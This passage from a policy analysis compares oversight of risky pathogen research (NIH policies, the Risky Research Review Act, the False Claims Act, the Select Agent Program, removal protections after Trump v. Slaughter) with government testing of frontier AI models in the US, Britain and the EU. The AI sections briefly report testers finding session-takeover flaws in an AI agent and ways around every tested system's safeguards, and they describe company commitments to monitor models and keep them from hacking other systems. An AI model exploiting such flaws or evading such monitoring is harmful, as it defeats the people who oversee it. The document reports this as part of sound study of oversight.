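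Neither the policy nor the accompanying NIH notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), names any members of the panel. According to the notice, the projects NIH flagged in 2025 stay paused until both the panel and the guidance exist. NIH therefore has a reason to get the panel running quickly, and the panel will probably begin with a queue of scientists who have waited more than a year.

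The draft biohazard policy that NIH (2026) opened for comment until October 19 would also require each institution to give a written assurance that it will follow NIH's everyday laboratory safety rules. NIH, as sponsor, would gain a new power to approve these assurances, which would last four years.

### The Risky Research Review Act

Senators Rand Paul and Gary Peters want Congress to take decisions about funding dangerous research away from the agencies that fund it. The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), S. 854, would give those decisions to a new independent agency, the Life Sciences Research Security Board, which would decide by majority vote.

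The president would appoint nine members after considering names suggested by the leaders of two congressional committees:

- an executive director, whom the Senate would have to confirm
- five scientists from outside the government
- two national security experts from outside the government
- one biosafety expert from outside the government.

Members could serve up to two four-year terms, and anyone who had been a federal employee in the previous three years could not join. At most four members at a time could be current or former employees or subcontractors of NIAID, the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, or the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Since approval required a majority vote, those four could not approve a project on their own if all nine members voted.

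This limit doesn't mention university scientists supported by NIAID grants, who may depend on the institute more than a former employee does. Members may also keep outside jobs. The bill partly addresses these gaps by treating a member's participation in high-risk research as a potential conflict of interest, which the Office of Government Ethics would examine. The board could then remove the member or ask her to recuse herself from a decision.

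The president could remove members only for reasons such as neglect of duty or misconduct, and would have to explain each removal to Congress within ten days. These protections are stronger than any in the 2026 policy, but the dismissal of a Nuclear Regulatory Commission member in 2025 suggests that they might not work in practice.

The bill goes furthest in how it would refer projects to the board. Applicants would have to state under penalty of perjury whether their research was high-risk. Agencies would have to notify the board 30 days before making any life sciences award, and the board could delay any of these awards for review. If the board and an agency disagreed about whether a project was high-risk, the board would decide.

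The bill also settles some old arguments over definitions by naming mpox and the whole group of coronaviruses to which SARS belongs, including the SARS-like viruses in the EcoHealth grant. According to the Office of Senator Rand Paul's *Dr. Rand Paul’s Bipartisan Risky Research Review Act Approved* (2025), Representative Morgan Griffith, who introduced the House version, said the EcoHealth case proved that NIH could not properly review risky applications. If vague rules caused much of the trouble in that case, the clearer list might help as much as the new board.

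The funding agency would still control one kind of referral. If a project unexpectedly became dangerous after it started, the scientist would have to pause it within 24 hours and tell the agency, whose head would decide whether it now counted as high-risk. If not, the work could resume, and the bill doesn't require the agency to tell the board. The EcoHealth viruses that grew faster than expected in mice would have raised the question of whether the project had become high-risk.

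The bill also responds to the usual objections to a separate reviewer. The board would have to consider a project's benefits as well as its risks, and no single factor would decide the outcome. Each agency would lend the board at least one full-time employee for technical help. Agency employees could not "directly or indirectly influence" a decision about their own agency's research, which would rule out the kind of private editing that NIH did in the SUPPORT dispute. But technical advice is bound to influence a decision, so the board would have to distinguish technical help from lobbying.

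The board would normally have 120 days for each review. In an emergency, the agency could fund the research temporarily if the board had not answered within 15 days. The bill authorises $30 million a year and up to 25 staff besides the executive director. Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee material on an earlier version quotes Richard Ebright's estimate that its definitions would cover less than 0.1% of biomedical research. If he is right, 25 people could probably handle the full reviews, but they would also have to read the notices for everything else.

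The committee voted 11–2 in July 2025 to advance the bill. On September 17, it sent the bill unchanged to the full Senate, where it went on the calendar of bills ready for debate.

### A proposal for a wider authority

The board would review only research proposed for federal funding. Snyder, Epstein and colleagues (2025) proposed a much larger agency that would cover all American research, whoever paid for it. They wrote their paper, *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority to Safeguard U.S. Leadership*, for the Scowcroft Institute at Texas A&M University. One of them, Robert Kadlec, had led ASPR when it was coordinating the P3CO reviews.

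The proposed agency would be separate from every department that funds, conducts or promotes life sciences research, and it would report to the president. Its own panel would review work on the most dangerous pathogens. Universities would review ordinary dual-use research, and the agency could comment on their decisions but overrule them only in extreme cases. It would also take over the select agent programme from CDC and the Department of Agriculture. Scientists could appeal to a board that included outside experts.

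Snyder and colleagues count at least eight federal programmes that now share this work, with nobody clearly in charge. They note that Switzerland, Canada and Britain have more unified systems and do at least as well as the United States in research. This comparison makes it less likely that unified oversight would cripple American science, but it can't show that such oversight makes laboratories safer. They acknowledge that there is little evidence that many existing safety requirements work.

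They also say that independence would protect the agency from undue political influence. Independence would protect it from NIH, but an agency that reports directly to the president has no department head to shield it from White House pressure.

### Reactions to the 2026 policy

Jay Bhattacharya has supported both the bill and the policy. In 2024, as a professor at Stanford University, he endorsed an earlier version of Paul's bill because scientists would no longer have "carte blanche to regulate themselves". In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, Bhattacharya (2026), by then NIH's director, announced a policy that lets NIH make the final decisions about its own grants. The two positions aren't necessarily inconsistent, since an NIH director can't pass a law and the policy doesn't prevent Congress from creating the board. But he promises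 "independent, top-down assessments" in the statement without mentioning that the agencies can reject them.

Simon Wain-Hobson, an emeritus professor at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, has made a similar shift. He endorsed Paul's earlier bill, arguing that the country needed a committee "independent of the NIH and backed up by law". In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), he nonetheless welcomed a policy that meets neither condition. He was pleased that it bans experiments like the H5N1 ferret studies and allows case-by-case judgement in grey areas.

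Scientists who oppose the policy, including those at ASM, mostly object to the ban. In August 2026, W. Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff argued in the Baltimore Sun that the country needs gain-of-function research to detect, prevent and treat diseases that could cause pandemics. In *Headwinds and harm*, Wain-Hobson (2026) replied that they had confused ordinary gain-of-function research with the dangerous kind. He challenged them to name one diagnostic test, drug or vaccine that the dangerous kind had helped produce.

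A more independent panel wouldn't end the argument over which experiments are worth the risk. It would affect who decides while experts continue to disagree, and the 2026 policy and the Senate bill differ greatly on who that should be.

| | P3CO framework, 2017 | Policy of May 2024 | Policy of July 2026 | Risky Research Review Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who refers | The funding agency | The scientist and her institution, then the funding agency | The scientist and her institution, then the funding agency; the panel may audit | The applicant and the funding agency; the board can call in any proposed award |
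| Who reviews | A group inside HHS | The funding agency, or its department for the most dangerous work | One panel for the whole government, which the funding agencies set up | An independent board |
| Who decides | The funding agency | The funding agency | The funding agency | The board |
| Protection for reviewers | None specified | None specified | None specified | Four-year terms and removal only for cause |
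| Sponsor's role compared with P3CO | – | Smaller in referral, otherwise similar | Smaller in referral and review, but it still decides | Mostly advice and information, plus referral of projects already under way |

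## Funding conditions and statutes as the legal basis for review

The P3CO framework, the 2024 policy and the 2026 policy all work through grants. Their rules are funding conditions, which bind only those who accept public money, such as universities with federal grants. None of them makes it illegal to do a dangerous experiment. Congress can go further by passing a statute, which can also bind people who take no public money, as it did for private reactors in 1954 and for select agents in 2002. A reviewer who relies only on funding conditions can stop less research than one with a statute, however independent the reviewer is.

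### How a funding condition binds

If NIH funds the virologist's bird flu project, the legal recipient of the grant is her university. The award comes with written terms, which the university accepts by drawing the money. If the university breaks them, NIH can withhold payments, refuse to cover some costs, or suspend or end the grant. In serious cases HHS can also debar the university, which bars it from awards across the federal government, usually for no more than three years.

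The U.S. Government's July 2026 policy makes the penalties harsher. An institution that breaks the rules may lose its current funding immediately and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. A violation by one scientist may also count as a violation by her institution. A big university can have hundreds of federal grants at stake, so its administrators have good reason to watch her project closely.

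The penalties also apply to a scientist who fails to notice that her work has become DGOF research. Once she notices, she must stop and tell the agency within 24 hours. The penalties should make scientists more watchful, but they also give a scientist who notices late a reason to stay silent, because reporting the result means admitting the violation.

Almost every penalty in the policy is one an agency "may" impose, so enforcement depends largely on whether the sponsor is willing to punish its own grantee and give up research it chose. HHS, not NIAID, suspended EcoHealth, two weeks after a House subcommittee had called for its debarment. NIH can act quickly when its leaders want to, as it did in 2025 when it ended many grants because they no longer matched the administration's priorities.

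Funding conditions are weakest in the government's own laboratories. If NIH scientists broke the policy, NIH could not realistically debar itself and would have to discipline its own staff or cut its own research budget.

### False certifications and the False Claims Act

In Executive Order 14292, President Trump told agencies to add a term to their life sciences awards requiring the recipient to agree that following the rules is "material" to the government's decision to pay. The 2026 policy repeats this term.

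Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863 to punish suppliers who cheated the Union army. Anyone who knowingly makes a false statement to get federal money owes the government three times its loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. The statement must be material, meaning that it could influence the decision to pay.

Suppose the virologist expects her altered virus to spread between mammals but signs a statement that it won't, and the university certifies the statement although its officials know it is false. NIH then pays the university $2 million. If a court counted the whole grant as the government's loss, the university would owe $6 million plus penalties. In 2012, an appeals court calculated the loss this way in a case about an NIH training grant at Cornell's medical college.

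The Act also lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. In 2019 Duke University paid $112.5 million to settle claims that it had used faked data to win federal research grants, and the former laboratory analyst who brought the case received more than $30 million. A technician who knows that a safety certification is false therefore has a financial reason to expose it and can sue without NIH's agreement.

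The False Claims Act weakens the sponsor's control over enforcement, because the Justice Department or a whistleblower can bring a case and a court decides it. But the Act punishes only false claims, so a scientist who describes a risky project honestly owes nothing if NIH mistakenly funds it. Honest mistakes by the scientist don't count as false claims either, although reckless ones do. Because "substantial risk" is vague, it would often be hard to prove that a scientist knew her project met that standard.

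A lenient sponsor can also weaken a lawsuit. In a 2016 case about a Massachusetts mental health clinic, the Supreme Court ruled that the government can't make a rule material merely by calling it material. If an agency knows that a recipient has broken a rule and keeps paying, that is strong evidence that the rule isn't material. So if NIH learned of a university's violations and kept paying, the university could use that leniency in its defence.

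The virologist's university may be safe from whistleblower suits because the Supreme Court held in 2000 that private citizens can't use the Act to sue a state, a ruling that protects most state universities. For other institutions, much will depend on how agencies word their awards. Baer (2026), in *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects*, a law firm's client guide, notes that the wording will determine which invoices, progress reports and certifications count as promises of compliance.

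### Research without federal money

In October 2022, scientists at Boston University reported that they had put the spike protein of the mild Omicron variant onto an early strain of SARS-CoV-2. The hybrid killed 80% of infected mice, while Omicron killed none and the early strain killed all. NIAID officials had not known about the experiment, and the university replied that it had no duty to tell them because it had paid for the work itself. However, Boston requires permits for high-containment laboratories regardless of who funds their work, and the city's public health commission had approved the research.

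The 2026 policy partly closes this gap. An institution that takes any federal life sciences money must now look for DGOF and potential DGOF research among its privately funded projects and report it each year to its main federal funder. Baer calls this institution-wide reach one of the policy's most consequential features. The policy encourages institutions to have procedures for preventing and stopping DGOF research, but it doesn't forbid the work when it is privately funded. It also lets agencies treat the reports as confidential business information, so the public may never see them.

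A company that takes no federal money has no duties under the policy. The government encourages such companies to adopt similar procedures and warns that those that don't may find it harder to get federal money later, but this doesn't deter companies that don't want federal money. In a footnote, the government acknowledges that "additional statutory action is required" to stop all DGOF research by American organisations. An interagency working group will explore the options.

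It is hard to judge how much research falls into this gap. GAO has repeatedly asked for a single federal body to assess the combined risks of the country's high-containment laboratories, including those from privately funded work on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. As of December 2025, the government had not created one. Some states have acted without waiting for Congress. In 2023, Florida banned research that is reasonably likely to create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, regardless of funding source. A company can still do the same work in another state.

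### What the Select Agent Program licenses, inspects and punishes

One federal statute, the Bioterrorism Act of 2002, already applies to private laboratories. Congress passed it after someone mailed anthrax to politicians and journalists, and it is the basis of the Federal Select Agent Program. CDC runs the program for pathogens that threaten people, and the Department of Agriculture runs it for those that threaten animals and plants.

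Any laboratory that wants to keep a listed pathogen or toxin must register, whether it belongs to a university, a company or the government. The FBI checks everyone who will have access. Inspectors examine the laboratory's safety, security and records before it registers and at each renewal, which is due at least every three years. They can also arrive unannounced. The laboratory must report any theft, loss or release. A few experiments, such as making a listed pathogen resistant to a drug that doctors use against it, need separate approval in advance.

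The programme can suspend or revoke a registration, after which the laboratory can't legally keep the pathogen. The 2002 Act allowed fines of up to $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for an organisation, and adjustments for inflation have since raised these limits. Someone who knowingly keeps a listed pathogen without registering can go to prison for up to five years.

In 2007 CDC suspended all select agent work at Texas A&M University because the university had failed to report promptly that a worker had caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in one of its laboratories. The university paid a $1 million fine the next year. CDC could suspend the work without the funder's agreement, no matter who the funder was.

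The programme still can't replace the reviews in the 2026 policy. It covers only what is on its list, so a laboratory may be able to keep a newly discovered bat virus without registering. A few experiments need advance approval, but otherwise its inspectors check whether a laboratory can handle a pathogen safely, not whether a particular study is worth the risk. The virologist would need a registered laboratory to work with the most dangerous bird flu strains, but registration wouldn't settle whether she should make them spread between mammals.

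A statute does not make the inspectors independent either. CDC and the Agriculture Department both have laboratories registered with the programme, so they inspect each other's. Agriculture Department inspectors investigated in 2014 after CDC may have exposed dozens of its own staff to live anthrax. CDC normally inspects NIH's laboratories, although both agencies are part of HHS.

GAO concluded in a 2017 audit that the programme was not structurally separate from all the laboratories it oversaw. The programme had taken steps to reduce conflicts of interest, generally after outsiders raised concerns, but had not formally assessed all the risks of its structure. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive, a workplace safety regulator outside the health department, does this oversight.

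### Legal force and independence compared

The table sorts four arrangements by their legal basis and by the reviewer's distance from the sponsor.

| | Reviewer close to the sponsor | Reviewer further from the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Funding conditions | P3CO framework: HHS officials advised NIH, which is part of HHS | ITPRB: one panel for the whole government advises the agency that is paying |
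| Statute | Select Agent Program: two departments license laboratories, including their own | Life Sciences Research Security Board (proposed): an independent agency decides what other agencies may fund |

The 2026 policy moved the review further from NIH but gave the reviewers no power to order a scientist to stop. The proposed board would be based on a statute and sit outside the funding agencies, but the statute would mainly bind those agencies. Under the bill in the U.S. Senate, the board would set minimum containment and security measures for each high-risk project that an agency funded, but a company using its own money could do the same experiment without anyone's approval.

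The bill would make enforcement less dependent on the sponsor. If an applicant knowingly made a false statement about a project's risk, the agency head would have to refer the applicant for suspension and debarment proceedings, whereas under the 2026 policy the agency may choose to do nothing. Agency staff who knowingly failed to check applicants' statements would face discipline and permanently lose their security clearances. Applicants doing high-risk or select agent research would also have to disclose the funders of all their active research, so the board would learn about some private projects but couldn't stop them.

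A law covering private research would need to regulate the research itself, as the Select Agent Program regulates possession of a pathogen. The authority that Snyder and colleagues proposed in 2025 would regulate research directly, but the Senate bill would not.

### Whether Congress can protect a reviewer from dismissal

The board's independence depends partly on the bill's rule that the president can remove members only for cause. Congress gave many commissions this protection after the Supreme Court upheld it for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection and competition regulator, in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). The Court reasoned that the FTC's work resembled that of a legislature or a court and did not involve the president's executive power.

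In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He said that keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, but didn't claim that they had neglected their duties. Slaughter sued, and on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*, overruling *Humphrey's Executor*.

Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who answers to the voters for how his subordinates use it and so must be able to dismiss them. The FTC uses executive power when it writes binding rules, judges companies in its own hearings and sues in the government's name. The three dissenting justices replied that the Constitution has no provision on removing such officials and that the decision unsettled more than a century of law, according to the Congressional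 Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

Dozens of agencies have similar protections, which the Congressional Research Service now considers precarious. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission writes binding rules and licenses private reactors, so it is hard to distinguish from the FTC. Under the Court's reasoning, Trump probably had the power to dismiss one of its commissioners in 2025.

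The Court left room for a few exceptions. On the same day, it ruled for a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to fire. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* describes that decision as narrow. The central bank's protection rests on its distinctive history, which a new pathogen board would lack. The Court also left open whether its ruling covers bodies that use no executive power.

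A court would probably hold that the president can dismiss members of the Senate bill's board at will, because the bill places the board in the executive branch and the board would write regulations and make binding decisions about grants. Supporters of the bill might argue that the board fits that last exception because it would control federal spending and wouldn't regulate private parties. The opinion gives some support to this argument, since the Court described executive power partly in terms of carrying out the law against private parties.

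The board would probably survive such a ruling, because in earlier cases the Court has struck down the removal rule and left the agency in place. Its members still wouldn't answer to NIH's director or the HHS secretary, the officials critics of sponsor review have mostly worried about. But they would answer to the president, who is in charge of every agency whose projects they review. If he wanted a project approved, he could replace members until a majority supported it.

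Trump's order of February 2025 would increase that pressure. It requires independent agencies to send their draft regulations to the White House, gives the White House budget director influence over their spending, and requires their staff to follow the president's and the attorney general's reading of the law. The Senate bill gives the board "final and ultimate authority" over what counts as high-risk research. A statute overrides an executive order, so the board's reading should legally prevail, but members who can lose their jobs at any time have a reason to adopt the attorney general's reading.

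The ruling may also affect reviewers who are ordinary civil servants, such as NIAID's program officers and CDC's inspectors. According to the ABA Journal, Columbia law professor Gillian Metzger found it notable that the Court mentioned no exception for civil service protections. The Court didn't rule on these workers, and other precedents still protect them.

### What Congress can still do

The Congressional Research Service lists several ways to limit a president's control over a commission without restricting the president's power to dismiss its members. Congress could require Senate confirmation of members, a quorum, or more than a simple majority for decisions.

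The Senate bill already contains another safeguard. Agencies would need the board's approval for any new high-risk project, apart from the temporary emergency funding that the bill allows, so a president who dismissed most of the members would have to replace them before such a project could go ahead. But he could replace them quickly, because the bill requires the Senate's consent only for the executive director's first appointment. Requiring consent for all nine members would let senators reject replacements chosen for their willingness to approve a project. It wouldn't help scientists if the president wanted to block research, since he could leave the seats empty.

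A supermajority rule would probably do less. On most commissions, it forces the president's party to win over a member of the other party, but the bill tells the president to choose members without regard to political affiliation. Requiring six of nine votes would also make the board more likely to refuse worthwhile projects.

Congress could instead create a body that only investigates and publishes its findings. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished executive power from work of "an investigative and informative nature" that helps Congress do its job. GAO already works this way, and the president can't dismiss its head. A similar body for pathogen research could audit referrals and publish its objections to a grant, but it couldn't stop the grant. After the ruling, Congress may not be able to protect reviewers from dismissal by the president if it gives them the power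 to block dangerous research.

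## Governments that promote frontier AI and also oversee it

Congress has not passed a law requiring the government to review a frontier AI model before a company releases it. Federal officials test these models anyway, and in June 2026 they intervened in the release of three of them, while also trying to keep American AI companies ahead of foreign rivals. The British government and the European Commission promote AI and oversee it too. Applied to AI, the argument against sponsor review runs roughly like this:

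- Premise 1: The government has a stake in the success of AI.
- Premise 2: The people who judge whether a model is safe answer to officials who hold that stake.
- Premise 3: Their judgement affects what companies build or release.
- Conclusion: Their judgement will probably lean toward approval.

The argument also depends on approval serving the government's interest in the industry better than refusal does. It usually would, because delay costs companies money and gives their rivals time to catch up. But a government that wants its AI industry to prosper should also fear a disaster that turns voters against the industry.

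### What governments stand to gain

The first premise, that governments promote AI, is the easiest to support. In *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet about an order on testing AI models, the White House praises the president for removing "onerous regulations" and for protecting AI companies from differing state laws. In January 2025, Britain published a plan to spread AI through its economy, and the European Commission published its own plan that April.

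Governments also buy AI. In its *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the War Department announced deals with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to run their models on classified military networks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was not among them. A government that buys a product has a reason to look for faults, since its own staff will suffer from them. But it may not want to publish them, because an enemy could exploit them. Being a customer may therefore make a government more secretive without making it more lenient.

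A few governments own shares in AI developers or chipmakers. In August 2025 the United States agreed to buy about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. The Commerce Department ran the deal, and it also houses the government's main AI testing centre. Intel doesn't build frontier models, so the department gains only indirectly when those models sell. Qatar's state investment fund bought shares in Anthropic in 2025, but Qatar has no particular role in judging whether Anthropic's models are safe.

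Infrastructure deals give governments a different kind of stake in AI. In July 2025 the US Energy Department chose four of its own sites for private AI data centres. A government that has committed land and electricity to such a project stands to lose if demand for AI falls. Governments also directly sponsor some AI projects, such as the Energy Department's Genesis Mission for scientific research.

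All but the last of these stakes are mostly in the industry as a whole. NIAID's staff picked the bird flu projects they funded, but nobody at the Commerce Department chose to build OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A government can therefore promote AI enthusiastically and still be hard on one company, especially one it dislikes.

### The American testing centre

The second premise concerns the people who do the testing, who in the United States work at a small centre in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded the centre as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and also gave it the job of opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The centre therefore had a dual mandate, as did the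 Commerce Department, which runs a programme to export American AI.

CAISI has no power to demand a model or stop a release. Companies give it access voluntarily.

In September 2025 the centre reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than American ones, and Lutnick cited the report as proof of American dominance. The finding may well have been correct, but a tester that wanted to please a department promoting American exports would also have been happy to publish it, so the report is little help in judging the centre's independence.

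CAISI has found fault with American models, which is a better test. Also in September 2025, OpenAI reported that the centre had discovered two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites on a person's behalf. An attacker could have combined the flaws with another technique to take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them. This is evidence that CAISI's staff check American products properly, although a company loses little by announcing a flaw it has already repaired.

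The pressure on CAISI became much more visible in 2026. In April, the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic, where Burns had worked. In May, the Commerce Department took down a web page about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times (*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*). Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, three months after his selection (PYMNTS, *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*, 2026).

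By November the centre had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". It still had no permanent director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*). Critics feared the White House would soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money.

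These events strongly support the second premise. The administration could remove the centre's director, stop the centre from publishing and change whom it reported to, all without new legislation. The events are weaker evidence for the conclusion, because most of the reported motives have nothing to do with approving more models. Burns seems to have lost his job over a feud with his former employer. Cairncross wanted security to count for more in model testing, and some officials saw the order to stop publishing as an attempt to give his side more control.

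OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISI's role. The company may have expected gentle treatment from a civilian tester, or it may equally have wanted competent reviewers who could explain their findings, since security agencies may share less. The Hindustan Times reported analysts' concern that those agencies could slow down releases they considered risky.

### The British institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is also responsible for attracting AI investment. In February 2025 the department changed the institute's name from the AI Safety Institute and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The same day, the department announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using Claude in public services. The institute has tested models from Anthropic, a company its own department was seeking as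 a supplier.

Britain's AISI has no regulatory powers either, but it has far more money than its American counterpart, CAISI. Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The Associated Press reports a wider funding gap, with CAISI receiving $10 million a year and AISI about eight times that.

AISI's record is evidence against the idea that testers go easy on the industry when they work for a government that promotes it. In December 2025, AISI reported finding ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. In 2026, according to Transformer, OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models both listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. The difference in resources or the limits on what CAISI could make public might explain why none were credited to CAISI.

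However, AISI mostly embarrasses American companies. A flaw in GPT-5.6 is less of a political problem for British ministers than it would be if OpenAI were British, although they do want its investment. We don't know how the institute would behave if a British national champion had built the model, or if the British government already relied on the model.

AISI is also close to the officials who promote AI. Jade Leung is both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. This gives the institute a direct way to warn the prime minister, which CAISI seems to lack, but it also means one of the institute's leaders has to keep the confidence of a politician who wants AI to succeed.

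### The European AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office has the strongest powers of the three. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that apply to general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

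The AI Office is part of the European Commission's digital policy department, which promotes AI and helps run a plan to raise €20 billion for very large computing centres called AI gigafactories. Some of the Office's own staff work on innovation. The AI Act requires member countries to ensure that their national supervisors act independently and impartially, but it leaves the AI Office, the most powerful supervisor of frontier models, inside the Commission, which wants Europe to build more of them.

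Under the Act, a panel of independent scientists can alert the Office to a dangerous model, and the Commission can hire independent experts to test models. This is better protection than the P3CO framework offered, because a case can reach the Office without the sponsor's cooperation.

The enforcement powers are too new to have much of a record, but the Commission has shown that it will revise AI rules to help business. In November 2025 it proposed postponing the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The same proposal would have given the AI Office more authority over systems built on general-purpose models, so it does not show that the Commission wanted a weaker Office.

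### Who intervened in three releases in 2026

The third premise, that testers' judgements affect what companies release, looks doubtful in the United States. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order asking companies to submit their most advanced models voluntarily before giving them to other trusted partners. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, a May draft would have allowed the government up to 90 days with a model. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allowed up to 30.

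The order also gave the main work to other agencies. It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop secret tests (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Commerce was among those they would consult.

Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals, even those living in the United States, from two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both from public use. The administration also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to selected partners. By the end of the month, the department had lifted all its controls on Anthropic but reserved the right to reconsider.

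An administration that boasted of removing AI regulation forced a leading American company to take two products off the market, at some risk to the country's reputation as a supplier. This is the best evidence against the view that governments that promote AI simply lean toward approving it.

But the episode doesn't show that safety testing works. CAISI appears to have tested one of the Anthropic models days before the withdrawal, but its results seem to have had little influence, according to Transformer. The decision came out of a struggle among advisers, cabinet members and business leaders with access to the president. Politicians who ignore test results can withdraw a safe model because they distrust its maker, or release a dangerous one because a friend of the president asks them to.

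Five Democratic senators complained in August that this approach was "ad hoc and unpredictable", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They argued that customers who feared losing access to American models might switch to Chinese ones. The senators were partly worried that the government was harming the industry it wanted to promote, whereas critics of a dual mandate usually worry that the government will favor the industry.

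Outsiders can't easily check whether the new testing process is any better. The administration finished its framework by the August deadline but did not say what it contained. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later refused to give key documents to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit. Some secrecy makes sense for a test of whether a model can break into computer networks, since publishing the questions would help companies train for them and might help attackers. It is harder to see why the government must hide which models it has tested or how often it has objected to one.

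### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the administration took a gentler approach when President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance spoke that day of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

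The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its commitments at length. Each company promises to:

- monitor its models during training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems
- have an internal team check that these controls work
- work with an independent auditor or evaluator
- give oversight to an independent committee of its board, which must make sure that the company fixes any problems.

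Each company, rather than the government, chooses its own auditors, and the accord sets no common method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. An auditor who displeases a company may lose the work. Because the company both builds the model and runs the review, this is still a sponsor review, with a private sponsor instead of a public agency.

An internal team can be very useful because it sees problems during training that a government tester might not see until months later. The accord covers training, while the June order focuses on models nearly ready for release. A board committee also has more power over a model than CAISI does, because a board can order its own company to stop. But the directors have a legal duty to the company and its shareholders, and the harm from a bad release could fall mostly on other people.

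Administration officials met the companies on December 3 to set deadlines. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim to" have a board committee meet by the end of January to check compliance. These deadlines make the accord easier to judge than a general promise, because anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired its auditor. They leave open whether the auditor may publish its findings and what happens if a company misses a deadline.

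Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalties and says only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

The table compares the accord with the three public bodies on the same five questions used for human subjects, aviation, oil and Japanese nuclear power.

| | CAISI (now CAISSI) | UK AISI | EU AI Office | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
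| Who refers a model? | The developer, voluntarily | The developer, voluntarily | The Office can start a case itself | The developer |
| Who decides about its release? | The developer, unless other officials intervene | The developer | The developer, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model | The developer |
| Who appoints the reviewers? | The administration | The British government | The Commission | The developer |
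| Who pays them? | The government | The government | The EU | The developer |
| Who can see the evidence? | Officials; the public saw some until June 2026 | Officials and developers, and the public in part | Officials, and the public in part | The developer, its board committee and its auditor |

### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the signing, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new group, the Super Intelligence Force. Its members include the head of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael. The group reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026).

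Trump told the group to "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and also to protect Americans' interests, a dual mandate that lists promotion first. The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so it should finish around the beginning of February 2027. The group will also look at how the government could use its existing powers to respond better to AI incidents.

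Clayton believes the two halves of his mandate fit together. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). He thinks the leading country will be better able to deal with AI's dangers, including those its adversaries create. He has also rejected calls for a pause, pointing out that other countries would continue, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).

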